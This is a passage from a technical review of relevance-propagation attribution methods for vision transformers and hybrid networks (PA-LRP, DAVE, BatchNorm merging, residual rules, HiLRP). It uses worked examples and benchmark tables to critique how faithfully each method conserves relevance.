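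Part of that comparison uses a new score, Global Attribution Evaluation. It masks pixels in order of gradient times input and measures whether the attribution map changes along with the output. It also measures whether relevance falls on the high-impact pixels and, in a mosaic of four images, on the correct image. Vukadin and colleagues designed the score because, in their view, an ordinary deletion test only measures how similar two attribution methods are. The new score seems open to the same objection, since it gives higher scores to maps that agree with gradient times input. The mosaic also favours methods with a contrastive start, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the new rule.

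### Relevance that belongs to positions

The first block of a plain vision transformer receives the sum of a patch's embedding and a position embedding. Relevance that reaches this sum belongs partly to the position, and most methods discard that part. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, propose to keep it. Their method, PA-LRP, applies the epsilon rule to each entry of the sum:

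$$R(P_i) = P_i\, \frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}$$

where $E_i$ is now the embedded patch, $P_i$ its position embedding and $z_i$ their sum. If an entry of 2 consists of 0.5 from the patch and 1.5 from the position, and has a relevance of 4, the patch receives 1 and the position 3. Everything else follows AttnLRP.

Many newer transformers encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer instead of adding a vector at the input. For these models, PA-LRP collects position relevance separately in each layer, half from the queries and half from the keys. This requires relevance to pass through the attention weights, so it works with AttnLRP but not with CP-LRP.

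Bakish and colleagues construct an example to show how much omitting position can matter. In a layer whose query, key and value weights are all zero, attention depends only on position and the values are constant biases. Existing rules give every token zero relevance, while PA-LRP assigns relevance to the positions.

Position matters less in trained image models, but it still received 17% of the total relevance in DeiT-Tiny, 22% in DeiT-Small and 9% in DeiT-Base. It may therefore account for some of the relevance lost between the logit and the pixels of a plain vision transformer.

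The position-only maps cover the whole animal in examples with a snake, a bird and a shark, even though position embeddings are the same for every image. AttnLRP's maps are sparser and highlight particular patches, such as those on a bird's beak. Bakish and colleagues suggest that position relevance captures structure and broader regions.

A simpler explanation may be enough, namely that the position map shows which tokens the network was using. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the relevance of a position embedding is the embedding multiplied by the gradient at that token, and the gradient depends on the image. If neighbouring positions have similar embeddings, the position map would look smoother than the patch map, whatever the patches contain.

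For the final map, PA-LRP adds up only the positive entries of both kinds of relevance for each token. Dropping the negative entries breaks the conservation of relevance that the rules maintain. Bakish and colleagues compared the result with AttnLRP on ImageNet by removing patches from most to least relevant and in reverse, and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. They also compared the maps with object outlines.

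| DeiT model | Method | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | AttnLRP | 52.2 | 10.8 | 50.1 |
| Base | PA-LRP | 55.0 | 9.9 | 51.4 |
| Small | AttnLRP | 50.7 | 10.5 | 50.0 |
| Small | PA-LRP | 53.5 | 9.1 | 51.7 |
| Tiny | AttnLRP | 43.8 | 2.8 | 52.9 |
| Tiny | PA-LRP | 50.1 | 3.6 | 55.9 |

These removal scores are for the predicted class. PA-LRP was better on every model when the least relevant patches were removed first. When the most relevant were removed first, it was worse in three of six comparisons, including those for the true class. This pattern fits the pictures, since a map that covers the whole object keeps it intact while the background is removed, but does not necessarily rank the most important patches highest.

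Bakish and colleagues report ablation numbers only for text. On film reviews classified by LLaMA-2 7B, which uses rotated queries and keys, position relevance alone scored 0.771, close to AttnLRP's 0.779, and PA-LRP, which combines the two, scored 0.796. Without the step that collects only positive contributions across layers, PA-LRP fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP. The gain on text therefore depends on both discarding negative relevance and including positions. The paper does not separate these two effects for images.

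The combined map can also mislead, because it shows position relevance as if the patch's content had contributed it. Position relevance belongs to a learned constant, much like the relevance of a bias. Two separate maps, one for content and one for position, would be easier to interpret.

### DAVE: averaging over altered images

DAVE, a method by Wróbel and colleagues, targets both the noise and the grid. It splits each layer's derivative as described in the previous section, keeps the frozen map (the effective transformation) and discards the part that describes how this map varies with the input. In the one-input layer above, it keeps $L(x)$ and drops $x\cos(100x)$.

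The frozen map still has a grid, so DAVE averages it over altered copies of the image. For each copy it does the following:

1. Add random noise to the image, then flip it horizontally with probability one half, rotate it by up to 20 degrees and shift it by up to a tenth of its width and height.
2. Run one forward pass and one backward pass with the attention weights, LayerNorm denominators and gates frozen, which gives one weight per pixel.
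3. Undo the flip, rotation and shift on these weights, so that they line up with the original image.

It averages the weights over 50 copies and multiplies the average by the original image:

$$\text{DAVE}(x) = x \odot \mathbb{E}_{\tau, \epsilon}\!\left[\tau^{-1}\big(w(\tau(x + \epsilon))\big)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the spatial change, $\epsilon$ the noise and $w$ the frozen weights.

When DAVE shifts the image, the object moves but the grid stays fixed to the frame. After DAVE undoes the shift, the object's weights line up across the copies, but the grid lines fall in different places. For example, if a line one pixel wide adds 8 to the weights every 16 pixels, and the shifts are spread evenly over the width of a patch, the lines add 0.5 to the average at every pixel. The largest shift is about 22 pixels, more than the width of a patch.

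The averaging resembles a Reynolds operator, which averages over a whole group of transformations and keeps only the part consistent with all of them. DAVE uses only small transformations, so its averaging is not an exact projection onto that part. Wróbel and colleagues prove that it keeps the part of the map that moves with the image and, if the transformations preserve lengths, does not enlarge the rest.

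They tested four Base-size models: the original vision transformer, DeiT, its later version DeiT III, and DINO, which was trained without labels and given a linear classifier for the test. They used the grid and bounding-box tests described for B-cos transformers, with 500 grids in the grid test.

| Test | Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (%) | Gradient times input | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
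| Grid (%) | SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| Grid (%) | AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| Grid (%) | Transformer Attribution | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Grid (%) | DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |
| Box (%) | AttnLRP | 60.8 | 68.2 | 77.7 | 76.0 |
| Box (%) | Transformer Attribution | 80.8 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| Box (%) | DAVE | 78.6 | 82.2 | 82.4 | 83.4 |

SmoothGrad averages ordinary gradients over noisy copies of the image and barely improves on gradient times input, so noise averaging alone is not enough. Wróbel and colleagues illustrate each stage of DAVE with example maps but give no scores, which leaves the separate contributions of the freezing and the spatial changes unclear.

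Transformer Attribution assigns one value per patch and so avoids pixel noise, which helps explain its lead over AttnLRP in the box test. DAVE's pixel-level maps scored about as well there, except on ViT-B, where they scored lower. DAVE also improved on the built-in maps of B-cos transformers, by 4.3 points in the grid test and 9.1 in the box test. When these transformers had convolutional layers in front, the gains fell to 0.8 and 4.0 points.

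Both tests count only positive relevance, which favours averaging. Random background noise has both positive and negative values. The tests ignore the negative values and penalise the positive ones, so a map scores better if averaging has already cancelled much of the noise. Better scores therefore show that the maps are cleaner, but not necessarily more faithful.

The deletion test bears more directly on faithfulness. Wróbel and colleagues removed pixels from least to most important, and the class probability fell most slowly with DAVE's ranking on ViT-B and DeiT III-B. A smooth map has an advantage here too, because it removes the background in large pieces, while a noisy one removes scattered pixels from the object from the start. They do not report results for the opposite order, which would show whether the network relies most on the pixels DAVE ranks highest.

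### Does the average still explain the original image?

The frozen map is exact for one image, but DAVE loses this exactness by averaging over altered copies. For example, the unit $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 1 at $x = (1, 1)$, where its frozen weights are $(2, -1)$. If the unit is off in an altered copy, its weights there are $(0, 0)$. The average of the two is $(1, -0.5)$, so the resulting shares sum to 0.5 rather than 1. DAVE values therefore describe how the network treats images like this one, and are not contributions to the logit.

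There is a good case for such a description. The class probability changed little under rotations of up to 20 degrees, so the reasons for the prediction should not change much either. Few users would accept a pixel's relevance as a reason if its sign changed when the image moved by three pixels.

However, averaging hides any real reliance on fragile details, such as how an edge happened to line up with a patch border, and someone checking a classifier for flaws would want to see this. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid components contribute to the model's behaviour. Choosing the changes also requires assumptions about the task. A horizontal flip is harmless for most animals but not for writing or road signs. Wróbel and colleagues leave automatic selection of the changes to future work.

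The noise is a bigger concern than the shifts. For B-cos models it is mild, with a standard deviation of 0.2. For ordinary models, DAVE mixes the image with pure noise:

$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x + \sqrt{1 - (1 - t)^2}\;\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 0.5$$

At $t = 0.5$ the image has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of 0.87. If the normalised pixels have a variance of about 1, the noise is stronger than the image whenever $t$ exceeds 0.29. With $t$ spread evenly over its range, that is about four copies in ten. These perturbations are not small, and in Wróbel and colleagues' own measurements the original vision transformer was more sensitive to added noise than DeiT III.

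*NoiseGrad* (2021) adds random noise to the network's weights instead. This leaves the image intact, but the explanation averages over altered networks. A useful check for DAVE would be to count how many of the 50 copies the network still assigns to the original class, which would take little extra computation because the forward passes already produce the logits. If many change class, the average includes weights from images that the network classifies differently from the original.

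## Relevance in hybrid and hierarchical networks

In a plain vision transformer, every block repeats the same few operations on a token grid that never changes. Hierarchical and hybrid networks add operations that the rules for plain transformers do not cover:

| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional stem | Processes the image with several convolutions before the first attention layer | MaxViT |
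| BatchNorm | Rescales each channel using statistics saved during training | EfficientViT |
| Depthwise convolution | Filters each channel separately | MobileViT |
| Channel gate | Multiplies each channel by a number computed from the image | MobileViT |
| Shifted windows | Moves the token grid before cutting it into windows | Swin |
| Patch merging | Joins four neighbouring tokens into one | Swin |
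| Spatial reduction | Shortens the list of keys and values | PVT |
| Block and grid attention | Attends within local blocks, then across widely spaced tokens | MaxViT |
| Linear attention | Replaces the softmax with a ratio of two sums | EfficientViT |

Researchers worked out LRP rules for the convolutional operations years ago. Rules for the other operations are recent, and some of those operations do not need a rule.

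### Convolution and BatchNorm

A convolution is a linear layer that uses the same weights at every position, so the epsilon, z-plus and gamma rules apply to it unchanged. Where its windows overlap, an input contributes to several outputs and receives a share of relevance from each. For example, a filter with weights (1, 1, 1) moves along the inputs (1, 2, 1, 1, 2) in steps of two and produces the outputs 4 and 4. If these outputs have relevance 4 and 8, the first passes (1, 2, 1) back to its inputs and the second passes back (2, 2, 4). The middle input is in both windows, so it receives 1 + 2 = 3. The same calculation applies within each channel of a depthwise convolution.

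BatchNorm looks like LayerNorm but is much easier to handle. LayerNorm computes its mean and standard deviation from the current image. BatchNorm does so only during training and afterwards uses saved values, so in a finished network it is a fixed linear function plus a constant. With saved mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, learned scale $s$ and shift $t$, and a small constant $\eta$, it can be merged with a preceding convolution that has weights $w$ and bias $b$:

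$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \eta}}\, w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \eta}}\,(b - \mu) + t$$

The merged layer computes the same output as the separate layers but can produce a different relevance map, because the z-plus and gamma rules depend on the signs of the weights. Suppose the unit from the background section, with inputs (2, 1), weights (3, −1) and output 5, is followed by a BatchNorm with mean 6, standard deviation 1, scale −1 and no shift. The final output is −(5 − 6) = 1. The merged weights are (−3, 1) with a bias of 6, so the first input lowered the output and the second raised it. On the merged layer, the z-plus rule without a bias term gives relevances of (0, 1). Passing the relevance through BatchNorm unchanged and applying the z-plus rule to the original weights gives (1, 0), which assigns all the relevance to the input that lowered the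 output.

*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argued for merging BatchNorm instead of bypassing it, but noted that LRP and BatchNorm did not seem to work together in fully connected layers. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to more complicated networks in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. They call it "canonization" when a network is rewritten into an equivalent one without the troublesome layers.

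Merging is harder when BatchNorm comes before the convolution, because convolutions usually pad the border of their input with zeros. Suppose BatchNorm subtracts 1 from every position and a 3 × 3 convolution then sums nine positions. The merged bias is −9 in the middle of the image. In a corner, only four of the nine positions lie inside the image, so the bias should be −4. A standard convolution has only one bias per channel, so it cannot represent both values.

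DenseNets, a family of convolutional networks, also place a ReLU between BatchNorm and the convolution. Pahde and colleagues move the ReLU before BatchNorm, change its threshold to the input value at which BatchNorm outputs zero, and then merge BatchNorm into the convolution.

They measured the effect on 50 ImageNet classes. The faithfulness score in the table is the average drop in the class score as they blurred regions in order of relevance. The last column is the share of relevance inside the object's bounding box. Higher is better for both measures. Each cell gives the score before and after merging.

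| Network | Rule in the convolutions | Faithfulness | Relevance inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Z-plus | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| ResNet-18 | Alpha-beta (2, 1) | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| DenseNet-121 | Z-plus | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 |
| DenseNet-121 | Alpha-beta (2, 1) | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Z-plus | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Alpha-beta (2, 1) | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 |

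Merging usually helps, but not in EfficientNet, which is the closest of the three networks to a modern hybrid because it uses depthwise convolutions and channel gates. Pahde and colleagues conclude that the alpha-beta rule does not suit EfficientNet. That may be right, but it means that rewriting a network correctly does not guarantee a better map.

The "signal-takes-it-all" rule, applied to the channel gates, gives the gates no relevance. If a channel's value is 8 and its gate is 0.25, the output is 2, and all of the output's relevance goes to the channel's value. The drawback is that the part of the image that set the gate receives no relevance for its effect on the gate, as also happens with CP-LRP's fixed attention weights.

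Pahde and colleagues also tried 1,296 combinations of $\gamma$ on VGG-13, a simpler convolutional network, with a separate value for each of four groups of layers. A large $\gamma$ in the earliest layers improved faithfulness, localization and sparseness, but the best combination otherwise differed for each measure. Merging BatchNorm changed the best early-layer $\gamma$ for faithfulness, so a value tuned on one version of a network may not suit an equivalent version.

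### Residual additions

ResNets are convolutional networks built from residual blocks, and nearly every hybrid contains such blocks. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, asked how to divide relevance where the skip connection and the block's own output meet. If these contribute $h_s$ and $h_m$ to a sum with relevance $R$, their ratio-based rule gives

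$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R, \qquad R_m = \frac{|h_m|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R$$

They compared it with an equal split, and with sending everything through the block whenever the skip connection leaves its input unchanged. Gradient times input offers a further option, which divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions. Suppose the skip connection contributes 4, the block contributes −1, and their sum of 3 has a relevance of 3:

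| Rule | Skip connection | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to signed contributions | 4 | −1 |
| Ratio-based | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Equal split | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Everything to the block | 0 | 3 |

All four rules conserve total relevance. Like the rescaling in Transformer Attribution, the ratio-based rule avoids very large shares but gives positive relevance to a block that lowers the sum. The proportional rule keeps the sign. Its large shares are less of a problem than they appear because both branches start from the same input, where their totals partly cancel.

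Otsuki and colleagues tested their rule on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, scoring each method by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Their full method scored 54.5%, compared with 37.1% for Grad-CAM and 1.1% for an existing version of LRP. Splitting relevance equally lowered the score to 51.7%, and sending none through the unchanged skip connections lowered it to 51.0%.

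Heat quantization, a final step that sorts the pixel values into eight levels, had a larger effect, though it has little to do with residual connections. It raised the score from 37.6% to 51.0%, apparently in the variant that sends nothing through unchanged skip connections. Without quantization, that variant scored about the same as Grad-CAM. Quantization also produces many ties, so the order in which pixels are removed depends partly on how the software breaks them, and the quantized map no longer adds up to the output.

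Before quantization, the total relevance at three depths exactly matched the predicted probability on 100 images, where that probability was the output being explained. This is expected because the z-plus rule without a bias term preserves the total, as does passing relevance through BatchNorm unchanged. But as the example with a negative BatchNorm scale showed, this combination can assign relevance to the wrong input.

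### Four types of operation

The convolutional rules still leave windows, patch merging and the newer kinds of attention. *HiLRP*, published in September 2026, covers them together. Its starting point is that these networks differ mainly in how they arrange their operations, and much less in which operations they use. It sorts the operations into four types:

| Type | Definition | Examples | Rule |
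|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | A weighted sum whose weights do not depend on the image | Convolution, patch merging, spatial reduction | Gamma rule |
| Bilinear mixing | A product of two factors that both depend on the image | Attention weights times values | Hold one factor fixed and give the other all the relevance |
| Normalization or gate | A quantity divided or multiplied by a number computed from the activations | LayerNorm, softmax, channel gate | Hold the divisor or gate fixed |
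| Reindexing | Moves entries without combining them | Head splitting, window partitioning, shifts | Return the relevance to where the entry came from |

To extend the rules to a new network, a user assigns each module to one of these types. An operation that fits none of them, such as the recurrence in state-space models, needs a fifth rule, but the existing four do not change.

Four rules are enough to conserve relevance in any network built from the four types of step. If every step passes back exactly the relevance it receives, the total stays the same after any number of steps, in any order. *HiLRP* calls this closure under composition.

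The closure argument is correct, but it guarantees exact conservation only when every step conserves relevance exactly. Linear maps conserve relevance only up to their biases and the stabiliser, and small losses compound across layers. If each of 50 layers keeps 98% of the relevance, only 36% reaches the pixels.

The softmax also fits the third type imperfectly, because holding its denominator fixed leaves the exponential in the numerator, which is not linear and does not map zero to zero. This causes no problem in HiLRP's default setting, where CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed and no relevance enters the softmax, but it would matter if the queries and keys were meant to receive relevance.

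In practice, HiLRP is gradient times input with a modified backward pass. It needs explicit rules for only three groups of modules: LayerNorm and GELU, attention, and the linear and convolutional layers. Automatic differentiation handles reindexing and residual additions, so HiLRP uses the proportional split at skip connections. One forward and one backward pass produce the map and record the relevance at each stage, so a user can see where the total changes.

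Relevance propagation can start from any single number that the network computes, such as CLIP's similarity score between an image and a caption. This score is a cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so HiLRP holds the divisor fixed, as it does for LayerNorm.

### The audit for missed normalizations

If the software leaves even one normalization layer unmodified, the relevance passed back through that layer sums to almost zero, as shown earlier for LayerNorm, but the heatmap can still look ordinary.

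Modifying the normalization layers is easy to get wrong in practice. HiLRP runs on pretrained networks from timm, a widely used library of image models that defines its own versions of these layers. Those versions run their own code, so modifying the standard layer they derive from does not change their behavior. HiLRP therefore modifies each version separately. Before computing a map, it runs an audit that stops the program if any normalization based on the current input still uses its original code.

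This audit may be the most useful part of the method for practitioners because it requires no theory, takes little time, and catches an error that a localization test can miss.

### Patch merging

Swin reduces its token grid by joining each 2 × 2 group of tokens into one. It concatenates the four vectors, normalizes the result and multiplies it by a learned matrix:

$$y = W\,\phi\big([a^{(1)};\, a^{(2)};\, a^{(3)};\, a^{(4)}]\big) + b$$

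where $\phi$ is the normalization. Concatenation is reindexing and the matrix is a linear map, so the four types already cover the whole step. HiLRP treats spatial reduction and convolutional patch embedding as special cases of the same formula.

Leaving out the normalization for now, suppose each token has a single channel, the activations are (2, 1, 0, 1), the weights are (1, −1, 2, 0.5) and the relevance of the merged token is 3. The contributions are (2, −1, 0, 0.5), which sum to 1.5.

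| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, with ε near 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 3.53 | −1.41 | 0 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Z-plus | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |

*HiLRP* derives its method with the z-plus rule but uses the gamma rule in practice, with $\gamma = 0.25$. The derivation describes the z-plus rule as dividing relevance among the tokens that contributed positively, which is accurate for the example, where no activation is negative.

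Activations after LayerNorm are a different matter. Before the learned scale and shift, the entries of a normalized vector average zero, so some must be negative unless all are equal. HiLRP's z-plus formula takes the positive part of the weight alone, $a_p W^+$, and this leads to two problems. Vukadin and colleagues write the alpha-beta rule with the positive part of the whole product, $(a_p W)^+$, which avoids both. The table changes one activation at a time and again starts from a relevance of 3:

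| Activations | Contributions | Positive weights only | Positive products only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, 1) | (2, −1, 0, 0.5) | (2.4, 0, 0, 0.6) | (2.4, 0, 0, 0.6) |
| (2, −1, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 0, 0.5) | (2.4, 0, 0, 0.6) | (1.71, 0.86, 0, 0.43) |
| (2, 1, −0.5, 1) | (2, −1, −1, 0.5) | (4, 0, −2, 1) | (2.4, 0, 0, 0.6) |

In the second row, token 2 raises the output because its activation and weight are both negative, but HiLRP's formula assigns it a share of zero. In the third row, token 3 receives a negative share, which the z-plus rule is supposed to prevent. The shares can also become very large again. If the third activation is −1.2, the shares are (60, 0, −72, 15), because the formula then divides by only 0.1.

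HiLRP uses the gamma rule, which has a milder version of the same weakness because it also chooses which weights to enlarge by their sign alone. The generalised gamma rule from the background section also considers the signs of the activation and the output, so it would be a better fit after LayerNorm. The total is 3 in every row, so it does not reveal this weakness.

### Windows, grids and shortened keys

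Swin shifts its attention windows by half their size in every second block, so information can pass between neighbouring windows. Suppose a row of tokens A, B, C, D is split into windows of two. The first block uses the windows (A, B) and (C, D). The next block moves the row by one position, to B, C, D, A, which gives the windows (B, C) and (D, A). A mask stops D and A from attending to each other, because they are not neighbours in the image.

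If the shifted row holds relevance (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2), then A has 0.2, B 0.4, C 0.3 and D 0.1. The shift only requires returning the relevance to the original order. Skipping this step would conserve the total but assign every value to the wrong position.

Even when relevance is propagated correctly through the windows, the map can still depend on where they lie. Nishankar and colleagues warn that windows restrict how gradients travel between tokens and can leave artifacts along their borders. *HiLRP* proves that its map moves with the image if the network's computations do. Swin does not meet this condition because its windows, which are 7 tokens wide, and its merging groups, which are 2 tokens wide, stay fixed to the frame when the image moves.

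HiLRP's map still moves with the image fairly well. On Swin-T, a small version of Swin, its maps before and after the image was shifted by whole windows had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for gradient maps.

MaxViT's block and grid attention also change only how tokens are grouped, so the ordinary attention rule applies within each group. In a row of eight tokens, block attention might group tokens 1 to 4 and 5 to 8, while grid attention would group the odd-numbered tokens together and the even-numbered tokens together.

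PVT shortens its list of keys and values with a strided convolution, which combines neighbouring tokens. CP-LRP assigns no relevance to the keys, so all of it goes to the shortened list of values and then back through the convolution to the full grid. If the convolution's windows overlap, each token's relevance is the sum of its shares from all the windows that contain it, as in the earlier example.

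### Linear attention

Linear attention replaces the exponential in the softmax with a simpler function $\phi$, such as ReLU, applied to queries and keys separately:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j \big(\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)\big)\, v_j}{\sum_j \phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)} = \frac{\phi(q_i)\cdot\sum_j \phi(k_j)\, v_j}{\phi(q_i)\cdot\sum_j \phi(k_j)}$$

The second form saves computation because the two sums over $j$ are the same for every query. The attention weights still exist implicitly, but the network never forms the matrix of weights that methods such as rollout need.

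The attention head from the earlier sections can be rebuilt this way. Let $\phi(q) = (1, 2)$, $\phi(k_1) = (1, 1)$ and $\phi(k_2) = (1, 0)$. The dot products are 3 and 1, so the implicit weights are again 0.75 and 0.25. With values of 4 and −2, the network computes $\sum_j \phi(k_j)v_j = (2, 4)$, takes the dot product with $\phi(q)$ to get 10, and divides by 4. The output is 2.5, as before. Holding the queries, the keys and the denominator fixed assigns relevances of 3 and −0.5 to the two values, the same as CP-LRP with a softmax.

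When $\phi$ is ReLU, the relevance in this step has the right total even without a special rule. Doubling all the queries or all the keys leaves the output unchanged, so gradient times input assigns a total of zero to the queries, zero to the keys and 2.5 to the values. Individual queries and keys can still receive relevance, which CP-LRP removes. CP-LRP also avoids splitting relevance equally between factors, which would make the result depend on the order in which the network multiplies them.

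### How much of the logit reaches the pixels

Nishankar and colleagues listed AttnLRP as undefined on hierarchical and hybrid networks in August 2026. The software does run on them, but it uses plain gradients wherever it has no rule. *HiLRP*, which has the same first author, compares the results of this unmodified extension with its own. The table gives the conservation ratio at the pixels for 100 images:

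| Network | AttnLRP, unmodified | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The unmodified maps are not decompositions of the logit, although their highest points still fell on the object in 80% to 98% of images. The zeros come from missed normalizations. The inflation on Swin-B is harder to explain but could come from attention products that plain gradients count twice.

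It is less clear how much HiLRP's new rules contribute. Reindexing needs no rule, patch merging is an ordinary linear layer, and CP-LRP already existed. The table omits the fairest comparison, which would be AttnLRP with every normalization correctly modified. In the Swin-B ablation mentioned earlier, total relevance stayed within about 2% of the logit under both softmax rules. This suggests that much of HiLRP's benefit on that network came from finding every normalization.

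*HiLRP* calls its maps conservation-valid. It supports this with high-precision calculations in which individual operations conserve relevance almost exactly, and it limits the exact guarantee to the token level. The term is too strong for the finished heatmap. On EfficientViT-B1, the pixels' total relevance is only about 0.13 of the logit, so a logit of 8 would leave them with about 1. The paper's lower limit of one sixth is therefore slightly too high.

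Biases seem a more likely cause of this loss than the gamma rule, which does not explain it on its own. This assumes the software includes biases, although the gamma formula in the paper leaves them out. BatchNorm could also contribute, since HiLRP lists no separate rule for it and its shift acts as another bias. This would fit the low totals on EfficientViT and MaxViT, which contain many convolutions. Running the networks with all biases set to zero would be a simple test.

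Biases could also explain why conservation on EfficientViT-B2 depends on $\gamma$. Suppose a unit's inputs contribute 2, all of it positive, and its bias contributes −1.9, so the output is 0.1. Under the epsilon rule, the inputs together receive 20 times the output's relevance, and the bias receives −19 times. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the inputs' contribution grows to 2.5, and they receive 4.2 times the output's relevance. With $\gamma = 10$, they receive 1.1 times. A positive bias instead takes relevance away from the inputs, so the same network can both inflate and lose relevance.

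On EfficientViT-B2, the total inflated sharply as $\gamma$ approached zero and recovered only at the largest setting. *HiLRP* acknowledges this and says the default setting leaves some inflation, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.35 in the table. HiLRP uses a smaller $\gamma$ of 0.05 for the convolutions in this family, although this should make inflation worse. A user of this network should check the total for each image rather than rely on the average.

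### MobileViT-v2 and global normalization

HiLRP excludes MobileViT-v2 from its conservation results and lists three missing rules, for depthwise convolutions, channel gates, and a GroupNorm that normalizes over the whole image. The difficulty is the GroupNorm, since the other two seem to be covered already. The spatial-reduction formula is a rule for depthwise convolution, and channel gates are among the examples of the third type.

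LayerNorm in a plain transformer averages over the entries of one token, so relevance stays at that token. This GroupNorm averages over all positions, so every position affects every other. For example, let four positions hold (5, 1, 1, 1), with a mean of 2. Subtracting the mean gives (3, −1, −1, −1). The standard deviation can be left out, because the rule holds it fixed. If only the first result matters and has a relevance of 3, there are at least three ways to pass it back:

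| Treatment of the mean | Position 1 | Each other position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a linear function of all positions | 3.75 | −0.25 | 3 |
| As a constant | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ignored (identity rule) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The first option follows the four types exactly and conserves the total, but it spreads relevance over the whole image at every such layer. The second keeps the map local but does not conserve the total. *HiLRP* tried this option and found that it worsened localization without improving conservation. The identity rule looks best in this small example, but it hides the other positions' effect on the result, which would be a real omission in a network where the average brightness of a scene matters.

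MobileViT-v2 shows that an operation can fit the four types and still produce a poor map. Other hybrids probably have the same problem. *A Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Models for Multi-task 3D Brain Tumor* (2026) describes Swin UNETR, a network for outlining tumours in brain scans. Its encoder is a three-dimensional Swin, which HiLRP's rules should cover. Its convolutional decoder uses instance normalization, which also averages over positions, so the same question about the mean applies.

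### Other work on Swin and on medical hybrids

*HiLRP* states that nobody had published LRP rules for the operations that make a network hierarchical. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (Kasteleyn and Lucic, 2026), which appeared three months earlier, is a partial exception. It applied LRP to Aurora, a weather model built on a three-dimensional Swin with skip connections between its encoder and decoder. Kasteleyn and Lucic used the epsilon rule in linear and convolutional layers, the identity rule for LayerNorm and an equal split at skip connections, and wrote code to reverse the window shifts. They did not offer a general theory, but their choices overlap with HiLRP's.

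They studied the Great Storm of 1987, which struck north-western Europe. The backward pass started from the model's internal activations over Europe, so the result explains those activations, not the forecast. Relevance concentrated on the storm's centre and fronts, whereas on an ordinary day in 2020 it followed fixed geography such as Scandinavia. Masking the most relevant 1% of points in the North Atlantic region distorted the pressure forecast 3.31 times as much as masking random points.

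This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one storm. Random points are also a weak comparison because they are scattered across the whole region, while the relevant points cluster around a storm close to the area being forecast. Masking a compact patch of the same size and at the same distance would be a harder test. Kasteleyn and Lucic also used a large stabiliser of 0.25, which absorbs relevance, and they do not report how much of the total relevance reached the input.

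*Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information* (2023) takes an older approach, applying GenAtt to Swin without LRP. Patch merging changes the number of tokens, so the attention matrices before and after it can't be multiplied directly. The method averages the rows of the four merged tokens to make the dimensions match, but this treats the tokens as equal contributors. In the patch-merging example, by contrast, the z-plus rule gave one token 2.4 of the 3 points and two tokens nothing.

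Hybrids are common in medical imaging, but researchers often explain only part of the network. In *Vision Transformer using Low-level Chest X-ray Feature Corpus for COVID-19 Diagnosis*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a DenseNet-121 to recognise common findings in chest X-rays. They fed its features into a 12-layer transformer that distinguished COVID-19 from other infections and healthy lungs, and explained the result with Transformer Attribution. In their examples, the maps marked a single infected area in a bacterial infection and several areas at the edges of both lower lungs in COVID-19, a typical pattern for the disease.

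Transformer Attribution assigns relevance to the transformer's input tokens, which here form a 16 × 16 grid of convolutional features. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels in the X-ray, but the DenseNet computed its features from a much larger area, so the evidence behind a highlighted cell may lie outside its square. Propagation rules for DenseNet now exist and could carry relevance back through the convolutional layers to the pixels. The transition from the transformer to the DenseNet would need some care, because the transformer's relevance map is not itself a decomposition.

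Other researchers use a different attribution method for hybrids. *Four Transformer-Based Deep Learning Classifiers Embedded with an Attention U-Net-Based Lung Segmenter*, another study of COVID-19 X-rays, used LRP for its transformers and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, for its convolutional networks and hybrids. This is practical, but differences between the maps may reflect the methods as much as the networks.

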